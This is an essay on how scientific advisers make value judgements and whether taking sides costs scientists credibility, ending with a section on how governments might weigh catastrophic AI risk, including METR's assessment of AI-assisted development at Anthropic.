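Heather Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s tried to protect science from the period's violent cultural divisions by letting only reason and evidence justify a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this view in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". He thought earlier critics had relied on weak arguments, such as that scientists choose their problems and have ordinary human biases. Their opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to resist her biases.

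Rudner looked instead at the acceptance of hypotheses, which he thought any account of science had to include. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Most people would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but would accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

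Statistical tests involve the same judgement. A researcher who uses the common 5% level accepts that, when there is no real effect, she will report one about one time in twenty. With the same data, at a stricter level she would report fewer false effects but miss more real ones, and she can't work out from the statistics which mistake is worse.

### The threshold for action

Suppose engineers find a crack in a dam, and a minister has to decide whether to drain the reservoir before winter. If the dam is sound, draining the reservoir has a cost, a, and achieves nothing. If the dam would have failed, draining it saves b, after subtracting the cost of the work. A decision table, a standard tool of decision theory, lists the options in rows and the possible states of the world in columns:

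| | The dam would fail | The dam would hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Drain the reservoir** | b | −a |
| **Wait** | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the dam would fail. On average, waiting is worth 0 and draining is worth p × b − (1 − p) × a. The minister should therefore drain the reservoir if

p × b > (1 − p) × a.

Adding p × a to both sides gives p × (a + b) > a, so he should drain it if

p > a / (a + b).

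If only farmland lies below the dam, a might be 1 and b 9, so the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If a town lies below it, b might be 999, and the threshold falls to 1/1,000, or 0.1%. So if the chance of failure is 5%, the minister should leave the reservoir above the farmland full and drain the one above the town.

An engineer who reports only that the danger is "not established" could be telling the truth about both dams, and the minister might leave both reservoirs full. Suppose she calls the danger established only if its probability is above 95%, and he waits until she does. They are then acting as if a/(a + b) were 0.95, which means treating a needless draining as nineteen times as bad as a failure to prevent a flood. Even if neither of them believes that, the engineer has chosen the minister's threshold for him.

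The formula assumes that the minister can measure both costs on the same scale and cares only about the average result. Roussos points out that people also have attitudes to uncertainty itself. A risk-averse person prefers a certain $10 to an even chance of $20 or nothing, and a risk-averse minister might drain the reservoir at a probability below the threshold. These attitudes are values too, so the engineer should not quietly substitute her own for the minister's.

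### Reporting probabilities instead

The obvious remedy is for the engineer to say only "5%". Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should always do this. He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, and should instead work out how probable they are and let other people decide what to do.

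His main example was a batch of polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample and finds no active virus, so the whole batch is probably safe. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If the scientist gives a single verdict, it will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Applying the doctor's strict standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist gives them both the probability, each can apply their own threshold. The problem is worse for a law of nature, because people will rely on it in countless decisions where mistakes have different consequences.

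Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that a scientist who reports that the probability is 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so has made a value judgement after all. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when they are about probabilities, but he counted the objection among the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, would be hard to carry out, and looked nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

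Jeffrey has the stronger argument about private belief. Someone can be fairly confident that the ice on a lake will hold her without accepting a further claim about exactly how confident she is. But an adviser has to publish something. To arrive at 5%, the engineer chose which measurements to trust, which model of the dam to use and when to stop checking. These choices may not matter much. If she hesitates between 4% and 6%, the minister should make the same decision about each dam either way. But if different models give her 0.05% and 5%, her choice of model determines whether he drains the reservoir above the town.

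### Words, scales and hedges

The philosopher Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but wrong to reject his conclusion. She strengthens the argument by relaxing his assumption about how scientists must report their results, and by distinguishing private from public decisions. Scientists who don't simply accept or reject a claim may still have to fit their beliefs into a coarse official scale.

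The IPCC, for example, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10% and "unlikely" for those up to 33%. Suppose the engineer has to use these terms and believes the chance of failure is between 8% and 14%. If she writes "very unlikely", the minister will assume the risk is no higher than the 10% threshold for the farmland. If she writes "unlikely", he may imagine a risk of 30%. She has to consider which misunderstanding would do more harm. She could avoid this problem by giving him the range in numbers, but any summary short enough for a minister to read will leave something out.

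Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, has defended the value-free ideal by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. *To hedge or not to hedge* describes several ways to do this, such as adding a qualification, stating a condition, or giving more than one interpretation of ambiguous data. A toxicologist who isn't sure that a pesticide causes cancer in people can say that it does if people respond to it as rats do. Betz improves on Jeffrey by not insisting on a probability. Experts who can't agree on one can give a range, or an order of magnitude if they can't agree on a range. He cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors as an example. His proposal also answers Rudner's point about accepting probabilities, because nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before accepting a claim that is beyond reasonable doubt.

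*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. The standard of "beyond reasonable doubt" also reflects a value judgement, since criminal courts set it high because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Hedging can also go too far. An engineer who puts the chance of failure between 0% and 100% can't be wrong, but she is no use to the minister. She has to decide how much precision to give up to reduce the risk of error, and that depends partly on what the minister needs to know.

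Hedging is still good practice, even if it doesn't remove every value. *To hedge or not to hedge* argues that if a plain claim depends on standards of evaluation that many people don't share, scientists should hedge it before anyone uses it to justify a policy to the public. On this view, the hedge can involve values as long as it rests on standards that people share.

### Douglas on direct and indirect roles

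Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of their mistakes because everyone else has to, and she sees no reason to exempt them. Emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In her view, scientists have this responsibility when they choose a method or classify evidence, as well as when they reach a conclusion. A pathologist looking at an ambiguous slide, for example, has to decide whether it shows a tumour before anyone calculates a probability.

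Douglas distinguishes two roles for values, to stop scientists from believing whatever they like. A value plays a direct role when it counts as a reason for a conclusion. It plays an indirect role when it helps a scientist who has considered all the evidence decide how much is enough. Douglas allows moral and social values a direct role in choosing what to study, but only an indirect role in deciding what the results show.

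One of Douglas's examples is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors recommended in the late 1940s for problems including menopause and miscarriage. Regulators kept it on the market after evidence appeared that it was ineffective and dangerous. She thinks the assumption that female hormones were good for women made that evidence easier to dismiss, and so took the place of evidence about what the drug did.

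Pielke reviewed Douglas's book in *The Myth of Objective Scientists* (2011), for *Issues in Science and Technology*. He objected to another of her examples, an air pollutant that is correlated with deaths from respiratory disease but that nobody has shown to cause them. If controlling it would be cheap, Douglas thinks a scientist may responsibly acknowledge the uncertainty and suggest that there is enough evidence that the pollutant contributes to respiratory failure. Pielke complained that political considerations would then dictate how people interpret knowledge. He also asked what the scientist should do if controls were expensive, or if some people would gain from them and others lose.

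His complaint blurs Douglas's distinction, because her scientist isn't treating cheap controls as evidence that the pollutant is deadly. But Pielke is right about what an adviser should do. The scientist applied her own view of the costs when she could have told the minister how strong the evidence was and let him apply his. Pielke suggested that policymakers ask what scientists know about the health effects at various concentrations, or what each possible regulation would achieve. Douglas's distinction is most useful in cases like the pathologist's, who can't hand her decision to a minister because no minister can review thousands of slides. But the distinction is hard to enforce, because a scientist who wants a ban and one who is merely cautious may both accept the same weak evidence, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart.

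Rudner's argument therefore shows that an adviser cannot give a plain verdict without making a value judgement. An adviser can still leave more of the judgement to the minister by reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey advises, or by hedging, as Betz advises, though Steele is right that some of it stays with the adviser. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, sensibly concludes that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to exclude it.

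### The rest of the decision table

All these arguments concern what scientists say about how the world is or will be. Roussos thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on this, and uses the decision table to identify other places where advisers make value judgements:

| Part of the decision | What scientists contribute | Value judgement they may make |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | A warning about a danger | Whether the harm deserves the government's attention |
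| **Columns** | What could happen, and how likely it is | Which possibilities to include, and how much uncertainty to tolerate |
| **Rows** | Policies the government could adopt | Which policies are too costly or too intrusive to consider |
| **Cells** | What each policy would lead to | Whose gains and losses to describe |

Scientists who warned the public about climate change had to judge that warming would happen and that it would harm people, animals or the environment. Roussos compares such scientists to issue advocates, but says that asking a government to pay attention to a problem is very different from asking for a carbon tax. A scientist can ask for attention without asking for a particular policy. A science arbiter would be little help at this stage, because a minister who hasn't heard of a danger doesn't know what to ask.

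How advisers describe outcomes can be just as influential. In one of Roussos's examples, water specialists warn a government that a village may flood, and one option is to divert the water onto other land. If the specialists describe only the threat to the villagers and their property, diversion looks excellent, because their description leaves out the crops and livestock on the other land. The advice would favour the village even if all their probabilities were correct.

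The choice of advisers has a similar effect. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) consisted almost entirely of epidemiologists, doctors and biomedical scientists in 2020 and 2021, and at first discussed only Covid-19's damage to physical health. Closing schools harms children's education, and possibly their wellbeing for years afterwards, but estimating that harm requires other kinds of expert.

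SAGE also influenced the list of options. In February 2020 its minutes described restrictions on travel and movement as "draconian", and the group set them aside early on. It predicted that the British public would not tolerate them. Evidence could test that prediction, although Roussos doubts that medical experts were well placed to judge it. But whether such restrictions are acceptable in a democracy is not a scientific question. By the end of March the government had closed schools and imposed a lockdown. Roussos suspects that the scientists had reacted emotionally to China's measures in Wuhan and did not notice that they were making a value judgement. The minutes can't prove what the scientists felt, but they do mix a prediction with a moral objection.

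### Price's low bar for catastrophes

The threshold a/(a + b) gets closer to zero as b grows, so a minister should act on a very small chance of a very large disaster. Jeffrey had applied similar reasoning to a large benefit. He calculated that if knowledge is valuable enough, an inquiry is worth making even if its chance of success is only 0.001.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed as a rule for public debate that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday" as fearmongering. He argued that wrongly ignoring the danger would do so much harm that people who want to dismiss it need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously,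 though he didn't claim to show that the danger was real.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, a contractor, warned that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and argued for hours against launching. NASA officials were appalled, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but when the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. An official willing to launch at any risk below 1 in 1,000 would have launched if given the managers' figure but not the engineers'. Setting a low threshold would not have helped the official unless somebody had also explained that the estimates differed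 by a factor of a thousand.

Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could threaten the whole species. The limit, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, comes from commercial aviation. The comparison shows how cautious people are when only a few hundred lives are at stake. It is hard to turn into a rule, because airlines measure risk per flight and it isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight would be for a new technology.

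The usual objection is that a low bar lets in any disaster anyone can imagine. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always promise more, until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

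Relying on experts solves only part of the problem. Roussos notes that scientists who dislike uncertainty may be more likely to raise alarms and volunteer for expert panels, so a government may hear mostly from the worried ones. A new danger may also have no established group of experts. Unlike a stranger with a terrifying story, Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they expected to fail and had data on how it could fail.

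The objection is much weaker when the question is whether to investigate a danger than when it is whether to ban something. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000,000 units. A ban would cost 10,000 and certainly prevent it, so the ban is worthwhile if the probability of disaster exceeds 10,000/1,000,000, or 1%. An inquiry would cost 1 and, if the danger is real, would have a one in ten chance of leading to prevention. It would save 100,000 on average in that case, so it is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 1 in 100,000. A minister who thinks the probability lies between these two thresholds can consistently pay for the inquiry and refuse the ban.

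Even cheap inquiries add up, though, and a government can't investigate everything. A drastic precaution may also cause a disaster, for example if it bans a technology that would have led to the cure for a plague. An adviser who applies the low bar has to apply it to the dangers of acting as well. The minister should act at a lower probability when the stakes are higher, but the adviser must not treat the size of a disaster as evidence that it will happen.

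### Stating ranges, thresholds and assumptions

The engineer can do most of this in a short report. Suppose her models and colleagues give estimates of the chance of failure that range from 2% to 12%. She should report the whole range, explain why the estimates differ, and put numbers beside words such as "unlikely". Reporting only the average would hide a disagreement that might change the decision.

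She can then work backwards from the range to the values that would justify each choice. The formula gives a threshold of 2% when b is 49 times a, and of 12% when b is about 7 times a. She can tell the minister to drain the reservoir if he thinks preventing a flood is worth more than 49 times the cost of draining it needlessly, and to wait if he thinks it is worth less than about 7 times that cost. In between, the decision depends on which estimate is right, so it may be worth paying for another survey if there is time before winter. The minister can see how his priorities affect the answer without the engineer having to decide what a town is worth.

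Her report should also state her assumptions, including those unrelated to probability. She should say that she considered only this winter, that she left out the effect on farmers who use the water, and that she dropped the option of reinforcing the dam because she thought it too expensive, which the minister may dispute. Pielke calls this openness "value-transparent" science. Rudner made a similar recommendation in 1953, writing that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make.

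A minister may still want a yes or a no. The engineer can ask how much risk he will accept and answer by that standard. If he won't say, she has to choose a threshold herself, and she should tell him what it is. She could say, "Yes, drain it, if you are not willing to run a risk of 1%."

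## Does taking sides cost a scientist credibility?

W. E. B. Du Bois thought the public would trust scientists only if they sought nothing but the truth. Many scientists stay out of public arguments because they too worry that people will stop believing a scientist who campaigns. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2012. They typically describe a scientist to members of the public, vary how far the scientist takes a side, and ask how credible the scientist seems.

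A scientist can take a side by calling for action on a problem, by endorsing a specific policy, or by revealing which party she supports. People react differently to each, so a finding that one kind of advocacy doesn't hurt credibility may not apply to the others.

### Dr Wilson's Facebook post

In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The post had six versions. In some, Wilson described new evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others he called for unspecified action, for cuts to emissions from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear plants.

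*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, reports that Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants. Otherwise readers believed him about as much when he campaigned as when he reported evidence, and their opinion of scientists in general did not noticeably fall. In Pielke's terms, Wilson was an issue advocate when he argued against coal and closer to an honest broker when he compared several policies, and readers found him about equally credible in both roles.

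Kotcher's team concluded in 2017 that climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned his colleagues not to take them as permission to say anything they liked.

This was a gentle test of whether advocacy reduces credibility. Readers saw only one post, not the interview. Wilson was an older white man, which fits the stereotype of a scientist, and he didn't mention political parties. Readers rated even his advocacy as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible than other readers did, whether or not he advocated anything.

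### Flu shots and warning signs

Wilson may have lost credibility over nuclear power because the policy was controversial, but one example can't show that. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tried more proposals on 2,453 American adults. Each participant read part of a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the dangers. Others also read his call for a law to warn the public, such as one requiring signs about hand-washing in restaurants. The rest read his call for a more controversial law, such as compulsory flu shots every year. Participants then rated his credibility from 1 to 8. The table gives the change compared with the article that only described the dangers:

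| Topic | Law to warn the public | More controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| **Flu** | No clear change | −0.38 |
| **Marijuana** | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Severe weather** | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| **Climate change** | +0.30 | No clear change |

These figures come from *Correction* (2019), in which Beall and colleagues fixed errors in their data without changing their conclusions. The changes in Wilson's credibility are all modest compared with the average rating of about 5.8. Of the four more controversial laws, participants found compulsory flu shots the most controversial, and Wilson lost credibility by endorsing them. They found the severe-weather law the least controversial, and Wilson gained credibility by endorsing it. Endorsing a specific proposal can therefore help or harm a scientist's credibility, depending on what the audience thinks of the proposal.

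Beall and colleagues also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. Participants who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible, and those who suspected him of self-promotion found him less so. Participants did not seem to mind if they thought he wanted to persuade them, and on two of the four topics those who thought so found him slightly more credible. These are only correlations, so people who already believed Wilson may have assumed his motives were better.

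Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives firmer evidence about persuasion. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some participants to expect climate scientists to inform the public, and others to expect them to persuade it. Participants trusted a message more when it matched what they had been led to expect. This supports Pielke's objection to stealth issue advocacy, because people who expect plain facts have less trust in a message that tries to persuade them. It also suggests a risk for open advocates who become official advisers, since a minister who appoints a scientist to report on the evidence may trust her less when she campaigns, even if she hides nothing.

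### Objectivity and goodwill

Most of these studies measure credibility as a single average. Kotcher, Beall and their colleagues used the same nine ratings: three of competence, three of integrity, and three of goodwill, such as whether the scientist cares about society. None of the nine measures objectivity, so a campaigner who seems to care more can keep a high average even if people have begun to doubt her objectivity.

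In a 2021 study of Americans and Germans, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues asked about objectivity separately. According to *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a hypothetical scientist who advocated climate policies as less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and were more inclined to think the scientist was acting in society's interest. Cologna's team suggested that scientists' fears of losing credibility might be misplaced. This is more reassuring for scientists who write for newspapers than for those who advise officials, because officials may value an adviser's objectivity more than anything else she offers.

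Van Sebille and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on Pielke's categories. In January 2025 they showed 996 Dutch adults an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he gave only facts, as a science arbiter would. In the other he was an issue advocate, who told readers to remove their tiles and asked the government to do more. Readers rated him slightly more credible as an advocate, with average scores between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 across all versions. He gained most on sensitivity, one of the goodwill ratings, with no clear difference in perceived expertise, competence or trustworthiness.

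However, the advocate mentioned that he had removed his own garden tiles, so readers may have liked the personal tone or the good example more than the advocacy. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, but even on this topic, readers who worried about climate change tended to rate the advocate higher than the arbiter, while those who didn't worry tended to rate him lower. The effect was small, but it could easily be larger in a campaign over a more divisive policy. The advocate also didn't clearly persuade more readers to dig up their tiles.

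### Scientists at protests

Joining a protest is a more conspicuous way to take a side. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) studied this in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. In October 2024 they gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protesters either marched legally or broke the law and were arrested. In one version only ordinary citizens took part, in another an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest, and in a third he joined it.

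The researchers report their evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the data were about 38 times more likely if Fraser's conduct made no difference than if it did. This is strong evidence that one protester doesn't damage trust in the whole field. For trust in Fraser himself, the Bayes factor was only 1.85, which hardly favours either hypothesis.

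The study also can't tell us whether people would have trusted Fraser more if he had not taken a side, which is the most important comparison. The researchers could not ask about him in the version where he didn't appear, so they compared trust in him when he joined the protest with trust in him when he endorsed it. The conclusion that scientists can protest without harming their credibility is therefore much better supported for the field than for the individual. Many participants may not have paid much attention to Fraser either, since only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement when they described the article.

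*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison between scientists who campaign and scientists who explain research to the public. In its first study, 491 Americans each read about one scientist of each kind. The activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. They also found the activist slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists' comments about equally.

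The second study had 636 participants and used a more extreme activist, whom police had arrested for trying to block freight trains. The other scientist taught classes and answered questions about climate change, much like a science arbiter. This time the gap was far larger. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. They also trusted the activist's research field less, rating it 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for the other scientist's.

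Thürmer and colleagues think earlier researchers found no loss of credibility because they didn't include a neutral scientist for comparison. The new study took its description of the arrested scientist from an experiment by Friedman, who compared different kinds of public engagement and found no such loss. Friedman's students had given the arrested scientist a similar score, 6.11. The results differed because the new study added a scientist who did no campaigning, and people rated that scientist much higher.

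This explanation works well for trust in the individual but not for trust in the field, since Dablander and colleagues did compare protests with and without a scientist. But their participants rated environmental scientists in general, while Thürmer's rated scientists in the activist's own narrow area, just after reading about the arrest. Each of Thürmer's participants also judged both scientists, which made the contrast obvious and may have enlarged the effect. Outside an experiment, people rarely see a campaigner and a neutral colleague side by side.

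Other studies have found less evidence that advocacy damages credibility. Dablander and colleagues cite several in which it did not, including a 2024 study by Cologna and others of collective climate advocacy, trust and voting. They also cite research in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some countries and lowered it in none. Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, and the effects they did find were mostly modest.

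That is a fair description of the average, but the average combines mild advocacy, such as a call for greener gardens, with civil disobedience, such as an arrest on a railway line. The evidence suggests that mild advocacy does little harm to a scientist's credibility with the general public, and that civil disobedience probably does more. Civil disobedience may also achieve little. Fraser's involvement did not make people less favourable to drilling or more generous to environmental groups, and Thürmer's participants were less willing to act on the arrested scientist's findings than on the other scientist's.

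### Scientists with a party

The largest losses of credibility appear when people can tell which party a scientist supports. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) began *Politicized Scientists* by measuring how often American academics reveal their politics. Of 97,737 academics on Twitter, 44% had taken a position at least once between 2016 and 2022 on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

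The researchers then invented profiles of scientists, gave them political posts based on real tweets, and asked a representative sample of 1,700 Americans to rate them. The table compares each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one:

| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility | Public's willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong Republican** | −39% | −42% |
| **Moderate Republican** | −9% | −8% |
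| **Moderate Democrat** | −7% | −4.5% |
| **Strong Democrat** | −11% | −10.7% |

A separate sample of 2,000 Americans gave the same main results. Strongly Republican scientists were the least trusted, partly because participants from both parties marked them down. Democratic participants trusted Democratic and neutral scientists about equally, and Republican scientists less. Republican participants trusted moderately Republican scientists most, strongly Republican ones somewhat less, and Democratic ones less still.

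Kotcher's team found that advocacy did little harm to a scientist's credibility and Alabrese's team found clear harm, but the results don't contradict each other. Kotcher's participants thought Wilson was mainly talking about science, whereas Alabrese's saw tweets that placed scientists on one side of American politics. Those tweets were about policies such as immigration, though, so participants may have been reacting to the policy as well as the party.

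To separate the effect of the research from that of the political signal, Alabrese and colleagues ran another test in which all the scientists were economists. Some only shared research on a politically charged subject, while others also signalled which side they were on. Even without a political signal, research that suited Democrats made an economist more credible to Democrats and less credible to Republicans. Both reactions were stronger when the economist also seemed left-leaning. Signalling a party therefore has an effect of its own, but an economist who only shares her findings, a role close to Pielke's pure scientist, still loses credibility with some of her audience when the subject is divisive enough.

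A real event had a similar effect in 2017, when scientists and their supporters rallied across the United States in the March for Science. The organisers wanted to present science as nonpartisan, but The Conversation published a warning beforehand that conservatives might see the march as a protest against President Trump. Thürmer and colleagues describe surveys taken just before and just after the march, which found that liberals' attitudes to scientists had become more positive and conservatives' more negative. Attitudes to scientific research did not polarise in the same way, according to Dablander and colleagues. Surveys like these can't rule out other causes, but they suggest that an audience can see an event as partisan whatever its organisers intend.

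Scientists seem to know that taking sides can damage their credibility. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and the scientists overestimated it. The scientists also thought it more acceptable to give opinions within their own expertise than outside it.

### What people say they want

Unlike these experiments, surveys measure how people think scientists should behave in general. The largest, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), covers 71,922 people. Most people in most countries trusted scientists. Thürmer and colleagues report that 54% worldwide supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it.

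The answers vary with the wording of the question and the audience. In Cologna's 2021 study, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. In another survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, only 51% of Americans agreed that scientists should take an active part in public policy debates. Agreement was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. In Denmark, 15 focus groups of citizens, journalists and scientists strongly preferred neutral communication to political prescriptions.

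People may also approve of advocacy in principle but distrust a scientist who advocates something they dislike. Beall's participants showed how this could happen. Wilson lost credibility with them over compulsory flu shots but gained it over a law on severe weather. So a survey that finds general support for advocacy by scientists can't show how people will react when a scientist takes a particular position.

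Trust in scientists differs by political ideology even before any scientist campaigns. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* (2025) reports that people on the right trust climate scientists less in most of the countries it covers, and that the link is stronger in English-speaking countries. In the 68-country survey, Cologna and colleagues found no widespread lack of trust, but could not dismiss the concern that distrust among even a small minority might affect how policymakers use evidence. Such distrust matters more to an adviser if the people who share it hold office.

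### Officials and politicians

Almost all participants in these experiments were members of the public, and most were judging climate scientists. A science adviser also needs to be credible to officials and to politicians from several parties, and average ratings from the public are a poor guide to whether she is. Suppose politicians from both main parties rate a neutral adviser's credibility at 7 out of 10. She then endorses one party's policy, and its politicians now give her 9 while the others give her 5. Her average is still 7, so a study that reported only averages would show no loss of credibility. But if the other party wins the next election, she will be advising ministers who trust her much less than before.

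In Thürmer's second study, the average hid differences of this kind. Participants who called themselves activists rated the other scientist's findings 8.88 and the arrested scientist's 8.10. Everyone else rated them 7.79 and 5.98. The gap was also larger among participants further to the political right. Dablander and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that a scientist's protest divided the parties further, though Fraser played only a small part in a story about other people.

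Of these experiments, Alabrese's survey of 135 journalists from several countries comes closest to testing a professional audience. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalty for Democratic scientists was too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists had the opposite bias. These journalists didn't judge experts neutrally even though they deal with them for a living, and politicians have an even stronger reason to care which side an expert is on.

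Unlike survey participants, officials often work with the same expert for years and can check whether her information was accurate, which may help an open advocate. That may be why Bruce Smith's two congressional staff directors could rely on a lobbyist whose interests they knew, and why Rietig's climate negotiators valued long involvement. But critics of the EPA's early cancer policy distrusted one of its scientific advisers because they thought he was too committed to regulation. An official who is happy with a partisan expert may still avoid appointing her, because the official's opponents would use her politics to attack the advice.

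Climate scientists may also be a poor model for AI experts. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises researchers for assuming that people see all scientific occupations alike. Beall and colleagues cite evidence that the public trusts university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom it suspects of seeking personal gain. Many AI experts work for the companies that build the technology. But people can trust a speaker more if she seems to be acting against her own interests. An engineer who warns that her employer's product is dangerous might therefore gain credibility with the public, and might lose it if she called for rules that would mainly burden her employer's competitors.

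## What kind of decision does catastrophic AI risk put to governments?

Almost nobody wants an AI catastrophe, so the subject can look like Pielke's tornado, where people share a goal and only need to know what is coming. But a government that asks what to do about catastrophic AI risk is really asking at least four questions. Pielke's two tests, agreement on values and manageable uncertainty, give different results for each:

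| Question | Can findings settle it? | Role that fits |
|---|---|---|
| **What can current systems do?** | Often, for a specific task | Science arbiter |
| **How likely is a catastrophe, and when?** | No, though they can narrow the range | A broker of rival scientific estimates, as Jasanoff proposed |
| **What would each policy achieve?** | Only in part, because much depends on how companies and other countries react | Honest broker |
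| **How much delay or cost is acceptable?** | No | Honest broker or open issue advocate, with the choice left to the government |

### What current systems can do

Researchers can test whether an AI system can do a task, so an arbiter can answer many questions about current capabilities. One such question is how much AI already helps to build better AI. This matters for catastrophic risk because if a system could design its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI might advance faster than people could check it.

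In late 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how fast Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though people still directed the research.

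The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than an official might assume. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists more of METR's doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

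Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgement.

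Other tests have limits too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with supporting software that rival developers can't use. With the test's neutral software it scored 62.7%, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index of capabilities.

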